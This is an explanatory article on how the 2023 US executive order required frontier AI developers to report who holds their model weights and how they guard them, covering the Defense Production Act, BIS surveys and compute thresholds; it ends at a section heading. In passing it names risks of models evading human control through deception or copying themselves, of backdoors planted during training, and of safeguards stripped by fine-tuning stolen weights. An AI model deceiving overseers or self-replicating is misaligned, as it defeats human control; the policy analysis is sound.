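# Reporting on who holds AI model weights and how they are guarded under the 2023 US executive order

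## Model weights and what the 2023 order asked for

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, his main directive on artificial intelligence (AI). In section 4.2(a), he directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies building the most powerful AI models to report to the federal government on their training plans, their safety tests and their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. The reports had to cover who owned the weights, who possessed them and how the companies guarded them. The Commerce Department sent out one compulsory survey and then proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized that system.

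### What weights are

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. A program turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights start out close to random. During training, the developer runs an enormous number of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to bring the output closer to what the developer wants. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications and internet policy agency, stresses that the weights, and therefore the model's behavior, result from this process. Engineers settle the model's architecture, which is how the weights are arranged (how many layers there are and how they connect), before training begins.

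The White House defined a model weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model" that helps determine the model's output for a given input. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that ran the reporting, later published a draft regulation in the Federal Register (2024) with a slightly narrower definition, limited to parameters in the layers of a neural network. The two definitions are equivalent for the models at issue.

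Model weights are worth stealing because they are the product of expensive training. A rival who wanted to rebuild a leading model from nothing would need the training data, engineering know-how and computing power that went into it. The US research organization RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with a copy of the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it.

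Neither the cost of running a stolen model nor the need to know its architecture is much of an obstacle. RAND estimated that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). At that price, the $78 million for training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or roughly 11 trillion words. An engineer could memorize the architecture, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

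The weights of the largest models fill terabytes, which RAND argues makes theft easier to spot and block. But a few terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, and smaller models take up far less space. A model with ten billion parameters, stored at the common two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes.

### Using a model without holding it

Most people who use these models never hold the weights. When someone types a question into a chatbot's website, the text goes to machines that the developer owns or rents, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. A programming interface (API) lets another company's software send requests and receive replies in the same way. In both cases, the developer can see and filter the traffic, close an account, or withdraw the model.

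The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts the ways of sharing a model into seven levels, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download. Outsiders do not receive the weights at the first four levels, though at some of them they can chat with a model, as with Midjourney's image generator, call it from their own programs, as with Anthropic's Claude 4, or fine-tune it (retrain it lightly on their own data) through the developer's interface, as with OpenAI's GPT-5. At the remaining levels, users can download the weights and run the model on their own computers, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1.

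Users of closed models can sometimes bypass the safeguards through prompting, and NTIA notes that some have removed them by fine-tuning through an API. But the developer still has the logs and can cut off access. It can't monitor or cut off someone who holds the weights. That person can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, with far less money and skill than it took to train the model, and then share the altered copy.

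The developer also cannot get the file back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but copies already downloaded remain. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server that anyone could order to stop. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and on a Mistral model in January 2024. It also observes that securing particular copies is pointless once a model is public.

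Running a copy of a model's weights requires suitable hardware. NTIA suggests that large or heavily used models will tend to run in commercial data centers, where legal measures such as takedown requests are more likely to work than against a small model on a private machine. This limits what an amateur could do with a stolen frontier model, but is much less of an obstacle for a foreign government, which has its own data centers.

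### From promise to compulsory report

US officials were already worried about the theft of AI models when the White House began talking to the developers. According to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and the cyberspace ambassador Nathaniel Fick had both warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the White House held a further meeting on cybersecurity threats at the companies' request.

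In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments. The third, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to invest in safeguards against hackers and insiders for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The companies agreed to treat these weights as core intellectual property, which meant limiting access to employees whose jobs required it, running an insider threat detection program comparable to the one protecting their most valuable trade secrets, and storing and handling the weights in a suitably secure environment.

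Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. On a strict reading, OpenAI had therefore promised nothing about the weights of GPT-4 itself. The companies did agree to publish reports on what their new models could do and to work toward sharing safety information with governments, but no commitment required them to tell anyone who held their weights.

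White House officials described the voluntary commitments as "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. On 12 September 2023 eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls model weights "the most essential part of an AI system" and describes the commitments as a bridge to government action. An executive order was already in preparation.

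Biden signed that order seven weeks later. Roll Call reported in *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* that it codified the July commitments, but this is only partly right for the weights. In July the companies had promised to protect their weights and had no duty to report on them. Section 4.2(a)(i) required them to report on the protection but set no standard for it, so a company with poor security could comply by describing it accurately. But the new duty also bound companies that had not made the July commitments, and a company could not drop it when it became inconvenient.

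### What companies had to report

The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the requirement under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on industry and national defense. The requirement applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" what the order called potential dual-use foundation models, so a company could have to report to the government before it had trained anything. Companies were to report "on an ongoing basis".

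To count as a dual-use foundation model, a model had to meet every part of the definition. It had to be a model that was trained on broad data and "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that it learns from patterns in the raw material (by predicting the next word of a text, for example) without people labeling each example. It had to contain at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The White House gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception.

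A model still meets the order's definition if the developer ships it with safeguards against these uses. This makes sense because the safeguards are the part that someone with a copy of the weights can most easily remove. The definition is hard to apply directly, though, because nobody can say for certain what a model could do after modification. The order therefore relied on a provisional threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological data.

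Companies above the threshold had to report on three subjects. Item (A) covered any current or planned work on training, developing or producing such models, including the physical and cyber measures that protected the integrity of the training process "against sophisticated threats". The concern here is tampering more than theft. An intruder who can alter a model during training may be able to plant behavior that its developer never finds. BIS later said it wanted to know about companies' security partly because hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model.

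Item (B) required companies to report "the ownership and possession of the model weights" for every dual-use foundation model and to describe the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the weights. The order does not define ownership or possession, which leaves some doubt about what a complete answer would include.

Item (C) covered red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to find a model's flaws or dangerous abilities. Companies had to report the results of tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives. Reporting was due to start after 90 days, but NIST had 270 days to write its guidance. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on four subjects: help for non-state actors seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software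 vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. The interim wording covered only testing "that the company has conducted", so it did not require companies to run any tests.

BIS repeated the three items in its draft regulation in the Federal Register and added a fourth, covering other information about safety, reliability or national security risks. It presented the fourth item as part of the order's mandate, but the order lists only three. The order separately requires anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

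### The bureau that asked the questions

BIS, which had fewer than 600 employees in 2024, is best known for controlling exports of sensitive technology. It also uses mandatory questionnaires to study the industries that supply the US military, citing section 705 of the DPA as its authority to require answers. Its published list of completed studies goes back to 1986 and covers ball bearings, parachutes, ejection seats, footwear and, in 1994, artificial intelligence.

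Most of these surveys cover employment, finances, supply chains and research spending, usually to find out whether American manufacturers can still make what the armed forces need. Asking a software company who holds a model's weights and how well they are protected was a very different use. But using a survey let Commerce start without waiting for Congress or a new regulation, which is how BIS was able to send its first questions within the 90 days.

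### Timeline

- 30 October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin the reporting.
- 26 January 2024: BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Two days remained before the deadline.
- 11 September 2024: BIS published its proposed rule for quarterly reports in the Federal Register. BIS had posted the proposal on its own website on 9 September.
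- 11 October 2024: The period for public comment on the proposed rule closed.
- 20 January 2025: Trump, on his first day back in office, revoked the order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). He formally notified Congress of the revocation on 17 March, in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The quarterly reporting rule was still only a proposal.

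## The Defense Production Act power behind the reports

BIS questioned AI developers under *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), which the U.S. Congress passed early in the Korean War so that the president could steer industry toward military needs. Later Congresses have amended and renewed it many times. Biden could not give himself new authority over AI companies by signing an order, but he could direct the Secretary of Commerce to use the president's existing power under the act to demand information from "any person". Critics disputed whether that power extends to a software company's account of who holds its model weights.

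### Commands under Title I, questions under Title VII

Three of the Act's seven original titles survive. The powers to requisition property and to control wages, prices and consumer credit ended in the 1950s. The Congressional Research Service summarizes the remaining titles in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of things the military needs. Title VII contains definitions and general powers, including the information power in section 705.

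Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the president can require a company to take a defense contract it doesn't want, or to serve the Pentagon before its other customers. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary to promote the national defense. Section 705 only lets the government require a company to provide information. Biden used section 705 for the AI reports, so he never ordered a developer to sell, build or withhold anything.

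Someone who willfully ignores a questionnaire faces the same maximum fine and prison term as someone who willfully disobeys a Title I order.

### From section 705 to a questionnaire

Section 705 allows the president to seek information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", which is broad enough to cover a survey sent by email. He can require reports, make people keep records, have officials inspect books, premises and property, and take testimony under oath. The information must be "necessary or appropriate", in his discretion, to enforcing or administering the Act. Congress specified that this includes information for studies of how well American industry can support the national defense.

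Biden used only a small part of this power. His order told Commerce to collect written answers about weights and their protection. With the full power, an official could have visited a data center to see how a company guarded its weights, or questioned the company's head of security under oath. Commerce could also have asked the same questions of a cloud company that stored a copy of the weights, since the section covers "any person" and not just manufacturers.

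It is less clear whether the government could use section 705 to demand the weights themselves. A file on a company's server is arguably property the government can inspect, but inspecting property is different from taking it. Congress also wrote the section with ledgers and factories in mind. The order called only for information about the weights.

President Barack Obama delegated the president's DPA authority over industry information to the Commerce Department in Executive Order 13603, a 2012 order on preparing national resources for defense. Commerce then delegated it to BIS. Neither delegation had anything to do with AI, and Trump's revocation of the 2023 order left the 2012 order in force. Trump has since revised the 2012 order for other purposes. In September 2026, he let the Interior and Energy departments use certain energy powers independently, according to a local news site's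 report, *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

Congress told the president to write regulations ensuring that the government meets two conditions before using section 705. A competent official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must be satisfied that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. Commerce keeps its rules for industry surveys in part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and BIS proposed adding the quarterly AI reporting requirement there. The condition about existing data was probably easy to satisfy in January 2024, since the voluntary commitments had not called for reports on the weights.

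A person who willfully fails to provide what section 705 requires can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to one year, or both. If someone refuses a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. The government can also seek an injunction under section 706.

The fine is trivial for these companies, since the reported cost of training GPT-4 was 7,800 times the maximum. Prison matters more because it falls on individuals, and a court order is harder to treat as a business expense. But a prosecutor would have to show that the failure was willful, which is difficult when a company has submitted a report and the complaint is that it was vague. The order didn't define "ownership" or "possession", which made it easier to submit a vague report.

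Under section 707, nobody is liable for damages or penalties that result from obeying a rule, regulation or order under the Act, even if a court later finds it invalid. If the survey counts as an order under the Act, which seems likely, a developer that had promised a cloud provider to keep their joint security arrangements confidential could describe them to BIS without being liable for damages. Section 705 separately limits when officials can disclose the answers.

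### No power to set a security standard

Section 705 only lets the government gather information. Officials can use it to learn that a developer lets hundreds of employees copy its weights or stores them on internet-connected machines, but they can't use it to make the developer stop. The order therefore required companies to describe their protections, but it set no minimum standard.

The government could perhaps have subsidized better security with loan guarantees under Title III of the DPA, which can go toward protecting production essential to the national defense. The Pentagon could also have written security requirements into its own contracts. Either step would have covered only companies that wanted the guarantees or the contracts. A general duty to guard weights to a fixed standard would have needed a different law.

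The reports could still have had some effect on security. A company that has to describe its defenses to the government, with criminal penalties for willful failure to do so, has a reason to review them first and may fix weaknesses it would be embarrassed to report. Officials who learned of a serious weakness could also have warned the company or its cloud provider. Both benefits depend on the company's goodwill.

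### BIS's case that the reports serve national defense

BIS published its legal reasoning in the Federal Register in September 2024, more than seven months after sending the survey. BIS started from the Act's definition of national defense, which includes "programs for military and energy production or construction", homeland security, space, stockpiling and "any directly related activity". It also cited Congress's finding that the international competitiveness of American industry affects its ability to support defense.

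BIS then argued that AI was becoming integral to the defense industry. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers used it to improve maneuverability and accuracy, makers of satellites and radar used it to separate signals from noise, and security companies used it to respond faster to cyberattacks. Dual-use foundation models could improve all these products further. Foreign governments and industries were already trying to build such models into their defenses, so American suppliers would have to do the same to keep up.

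BIS said that if the military is going to depend on these models, the government needs to know how many US companies are building them, or could, so that it can step in if the supply looks inadequate. It also needs test results, because an unreliable model in a weapon could injure or kill people, and it needs to know how companies protect their models against attack for much the same reason. Finally, it needs to know about dangerous abilities so that the defense industry can prepare for an adversary who uses such a model, and so that officials can judge whether safeguards against theft and misuse are adequate.

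The argument repeatedly refers to whether the government needs to take "action". This matters legally because Section 705 is for information needed to administer the Act. BIS was tying its questions to what the president might do with the Act's other powers, such as subsidizing a type of model that private companies were neglecting.

BIS supported its claims about current military use with announcements and product pages from companies including Shield AI, RTX, Northrop Grumman and Nvidia, on subjects such as AI-piloted flights, sensors and navigation without GPS. These sources show that defense companies use AI, but not that they depended on general-purpose models near the reporting threshold, and BIS's claim about those models was a forecast.

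BIS also never explained why the national defense requires knowing who owns and possesses the weights. Its reasoning covers how companies protect their models, and ownership appears only where BIS repeats the order's list of questions. BIS could have pointed out that before putting a model in a weapon, the Pentagon would want to know if a foreign investor or an overseas data center held a copy, and that officials can't judge whether a company's protections are adequate without knowing where the copies are.

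### The objection that Biden stretched the law

Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market nonprofit that also sued for records about the reporting scheme, objected to the proposed rule in an October 2024 comment. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, and the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, made similar criticisms. They argued that the administration had stretched the DPA beyond its purpose and that Congress should set AI developers' obligations through legislation.

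This objection has some merit. The order's title refers to the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI, which sounds much more like technology regulation than military supply. It is reasonable for a government to ask about self-copying models and biological weapons, but an official trying to find out whether the Air Force could buy enough software would not ask about those first. The worry is that if "national defense" covers any technology that might one day matter to the military, it covers nearly every large industry.

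Complaints that the DPA can be stretched too far are older than the AI order and are not aimed only at Democrats. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have subsidized favored industries under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. That complaint is about subsidies, though, which can distort a market in ways that a reporting requirement can't.

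Defenders of the reports have a good argument from the statute's text. Congress expressly authorized studies of industry's capacity to support defense, and the purpose of a study is to learn what the government doesn't yet know. It would be strange to require BIS to prove that the military depended on a technology before it could ask whether the military was likely to. The definition of national defense also includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, which makes questions about cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier to justify.

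They can also point out that BIS has long run compulsory industry surveys and still does. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced a survey with BIS of about 500 manufacturing entities to find out what is holding back 3D printing in the defense industry, according to a notice carried by Newsroom America.

This history supports the January 2024 survey more than the proposed rule. A single questionnaire to selected companies looks like what BIS has always done, even if the subject is unusual, while quarterly reports with no end date look more like the supervision of an industry. Section 705 allows the president to "require such reports", with no limit on how often, and BIS described the rule as an ongoing assessment. But Congress also required officials to define the scope and purpose of each inquiry in advance, which is harder to reconcile with a system designed to run indefinitely.

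A court might also have applied the "major questions" doctrine, under which judges doubt that Congress meant to give an agency vast power through ambiguous language. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that the Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. It seems a weaker objection to the AI reports, because reporting on a model is a small burden compared with a tariff, and the Act explicitly grants the power to demand reports.

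Rozenshtein cites no court decision on the 2023 reports. The rulings he draws on concern tariffs, locked iPhones and social media companies' control over what users see. Courts also had little chance to rule on the reports. BIS never finalized the quarterly rule, and a company that objected to the survey would have had to sue or refuse to answer, which would probably have been more trouble than answering.

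The argument that Congress should have legislated has held up better than the argument that the order was unlawful, and doesn't depend on it. Congress could have defined possession, set a minimum security standard, chosen penalties large enough to matter to a large company, and made reporting a lasting duty. Section 705 only allows the president to ask for information, so the reporting would end under a president who didn't want to ask. The usual reply is that Congress was not about to pass such a law in 2023, and that some information was better than none. I think both points are right, and that the DPA was a sound basis for a first survey but a poor one for a permanent system.

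### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the DPA much more forcefully, against the AI company Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had directed in January that all the department's AI contracts should allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, but Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said the government would otherwise use the DPA to compel it.

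The next day, Rozenshtein wrote that Hegseth was probably threatening Title I, which he called "an enormous escalation" from Biden's use of Title VII. He thought the 2023 reports made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA doesn't apply to AI at all, but did not establish that every demand under it is lawful. He also pointed out that Republicans had called the reporting requirements overreach, and that Hegseth was now threatening something far more coercive.

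Title I of the Act clearly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' for a product that a company already sells, and the Pentagon does this regularly. But the government's power to force a company into a new contract, or to allocate its services, is largely untested. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, notes that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. He also doubts that the Act lets the government make a company supply something it doesn't ordinarily make. Commerce regulations let a company reject a priority order for such an item unless Commerce directs otherwise.

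Much therefore depends on what counts as the product. If Anthropic only had to drop its contractual restrictions, the government could argue that it was asking for the same model, with the same weights, on different terms. Anthropic could reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government here. If the government demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards, the company would have to produce new weights. That looks much more like a new product, and it also raises the question of whether the First Amendment protects a company's choices about how to train its model.

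The comparison with 2023 is fair on coercion, but it understates what the two episodes have in common. BIS argued in 2024 that the government must be ready to ensure that the defense industry could get these models, and that it needed reports to know when to act. At the time, this was a prediction about military demand. Seventeen months later, the Pentagon wanted one of the models badly enough to threaten its developer. BIS's claim about national defense now looks stronger than it did when critics attacked it. The threat also gives companies a reason to be wary of such reports, since a list of who holds the most capable models would help an official decide whom to compel.

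Hegseth's other move against Anthropic did reach the courts. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, The Next Web reported the following month. Rozenshtein had already remarked that it was hard to call a company a supply-chain risk while claiming that the military couldn't do without its product.

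### Whether section 705 is still in force

Section 705 was in force on 7 December 2026, but the Act was due to expire four days later. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times since 1950, or about once every 17 months. The powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again in October and November 2025, because Congress did not renew them in time.

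Congress has since relied on short extensions. The annual defense policy law of December 2025 moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 2004 of a stopgap spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), then moved the date to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

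Rosenberg (2026), in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, reported on 7 December that the Senate was preparing a large package that could include the annual defense policy bill, while House leaders preferred a separate funding bill. The defense policy bill extended the DPA a year earlier, so this disagreement could decide whether the Act lapses again.

A lapse in the Act would affect section 705 less than Title I, because Congress gave the president the power to obtain information "while this Act is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter". On that wording, if the Act expired on 11 December 2026, the president could still require reports until December 2028. The power would be narrower in practice, because the information has to serve the enforcement or administration of the Act, and there would be much less of the Act left to administer. A company that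 received a new survey on AI during a lapse would have a better argument for refusing than any company had in January 2024.

A longer renewal is pending. The House Committee on Financial Services voted 41–0 in April 2026 to send the DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, to the full House. The bill would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also bar the president from using the information power to collect sensitive personal data, and limit his use of Title I's priority powers to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. By mid-August the Senate had no companion bill.

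None of this requires an AI developer to report on its weights today. Section 705 lets officials ask for that information, but Trump revoked the order that directed them to do so.

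## Which models and companies had to report

Section 705 allowed Commerce to question "any person", but Biden wanted reports only from the few companies building the largest models. His order identified them by its definition of a dual-use foundation model and a threshold of 10^26 training operations, though in practice the threshold decided who had to report.

### The description and the number

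Section 4.2(b) of the order told the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update those conditions regularly. Until the secretary set them, the order required reports on "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences, such as those of DNA or proteins.

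Read literally, "any model" covers more than the description of a dual-use foundation model. A protein model with two billion parameters is too small and too specialized to fit that description, but it could still cross the biological threshold. A more worrying case is a general model that gives real help with a weapon but was built with fewer than 10^26 operations. It would fit the description but fall below the interim threshold.

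The order's description of covered models is hard to apply to a finished model and even harder to apply to a planned one, which Biden also wanted companies to report. The computing threshold works for both, because a developer has to set aside chips before training starts and so knows roughly how much computing it will take.

BIS kept the threshold of 10^26 operations in its proposed rule of September 2024. A company would have had to report only if it ran or planned a training run above that threshold, or if it acquired, developed or came to possess a very large computing cluster. The order's description of covered models remained in the rule's definitions and in the questions BIS would send after a company reported. BIS also changed several of the technical conditions.

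| Condition | The order, October 2023 | The proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed, in operations per second | 10^20 | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
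| Cluster location | A single datacenter | No condition |
| A multiplication combined with an addition | No rule | Two operations |

The changes to the cluster rule excluded some clusters and added others. Machines need fast links to train one model together, and raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) excluded some clusters with slower links. Dropping the single-datacenter condition brought in companies that join several buildings into one cluster, and stopped a company from avoiding the report by splitting its chips between nearby buildings. The words "without sparsity" exclude speed gains from skipping over zeros, which some advertised chip speeds include.

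The last row of the table matters because there is more than one way to count operations. Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Chips usually do both in one instruction, and some measuring software counts the pair as one operation, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI. Chipmakers' speed figures usually count two. Without a convention, a developer that had used 1.6 × 10^26 operations could have reported 0.8 × 10^26 and stayed under the threshold. The order's definition added to the ambiguity because it covered any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, which might include storing a number.

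### Working out 10^26

The computing used to train a model is roughly the product of the training time, the number of chips, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed the developer achieves. A cluster at the order's threshold has a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, so at that speed it would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real clusters are much slower than this, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30% of peak speed for large language models, which gives a run of about 39 days. For pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw data, Epoch AI assumes 15–35%, which gives 33 to 77 days. For reinforcement learning, where the developer rewards a model for good answers, Epoch assumes only 5–20%, so a run of 10^26 operations would take between two and eight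 months.

Nvidia's H800, a data-center chip, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so a company would need about 101,000 of them to reach 10^20. The chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and neither the order nor the proposed rule specified a precision, so a company might have had to report a cluster half that size. A company could also train a reportable model on a cluster too small to report. With 25,000 of these chips running at 30% of peak speed, it would pass 10^26 operations in a little over five months.

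The other method starts from the model. For each token of training text, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The program then works backward through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Together the two passes take about six operations per parameter per token:

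training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but activates only about 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 37 billion by 14.8 trillion gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold and close to the 3.0 × 10^24 that *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) uses as its benchmark. A model that used 405 billion parameters for every token, as the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 does, would need about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

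This formula leaves out everything a developer does to the model after pre-training. BIS defined training to include later stages such as fine-tuning, but it set the threshold for a "training run" and did not explain whether a company should add up several runs on the same model. California's later law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same number but avoids this ambiguity by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

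### The lower threshold for biology

Developers reached the biological threshold much earlier. xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of protein data, so the formula gives 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap developed it, so Commerce probably couldn't have made them report. But Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* counted more than a dozen models within a factor of ten of the threshold, and found that the computing used for such models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year.

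The word "primarily" meant that a model could train on a large amount of biological data without falling under the lower threshold. Galactica-120B, a language model, took more than 10^23 operations to train and learned partly from protein databases, but biology was a minority of its data, so the lower threshold probably did not apply. Epoch points out that a developer using 10^25 operations could train on all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences, mixed with ten trillion tokens of other material, and still not have to report.

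Most of the biological models in Epoch's dataset are also free to download. When asked who possessed the weights, their developers could have answered that they were available to anyone, and would have had little to report about protecting them.

### Zero to 15 companies

In September 2024 BIS estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It added that the order's threshold for models "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". Because the estimate combined models and clusters, some or all of those companies could have owned enough chips without having trained a model above 10^26 operations.

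The range oddly starts at zero, even though BIS had sent a compulsory survey to the leading developers more than seven months earlier. It may have chosen a wide range to avoid revealing their answers. For its remark about models in use, BIS cited an Epoch dataset that Rahman, Owen and You presented in *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024). They identified 81 models above 10^23 operations and put the frontier at about 10^25. They expected the top models to pass 10^26 during 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year.

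The question about the ownership and possession of weights therefore covered few or no finished models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold, and that Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra with 5 × 10^25, about half. RAND cited the training costs of these two models to explain why anyone would steal weights. The voluntary commitments of July 2023 had a similar gap.

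The proposed rule might have narrowed this gap. Once a company had declared a planned training run or a large cluster, BIS would have asked about the weights of "any dual-use foundation models", which the rule defined by description, without a numerical threshold. On that reading, OpenAI might have had to report on GPT-4 because it was planning a larger model. But BIS also wrote that it intended the requirements for models "that meet technical conditions issued by the Department", which a company could have cited to exclude its existing models.

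The European Union uses a lower threshold, 10^25, to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Epoch estimates that about a dozen American models already available in September 2024 exceeded it, from developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. With that threshold, Commerce could have asked who held copies of the models people were using, rather than asking mostly about the next generation, as it did with 10^26.

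### The first models above 10^26

That generation arrived just after Trump revoked the order. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3 as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch estimates that its training used 4.6 × 10^26 operations. At 30% of peak speed, a run that size would take about six months on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about three months on one twice as fast, so xAI must have done much of the work while the order was still in force.

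By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 operations, and had estimates above 10^26 for only two of them, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch put Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but labels that figure speculative and thinks the true number probably lies between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so Opus 4 may not have crossed the threshold. Epoch had no estimate for several other leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

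These counts are rough because most developers don't publish their training figures. Where Epoch lacks details, it estimates the computing power used to train a model from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch also can't count models that companies never announce. Compulsory reports would have given Commerce the developers' own figures and covered unreleased models, whose weights developers have the most reason to guard.

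In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment still reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. In May 2025 Epoch projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The uncertainty is large, with about 10 models in Epoch's cautious scenario for 2027 and about 80 in its aggressive one. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the lower European threshold by the end of 2028.

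The number of companies would grow more slowly than the number of models, because each leading developer trains several. Still, a scheme that BIS designed for at most 15 companies in 2024 would have needed a higher threshold or more staff by the end of the decade.

### Companies that held weights without training a model

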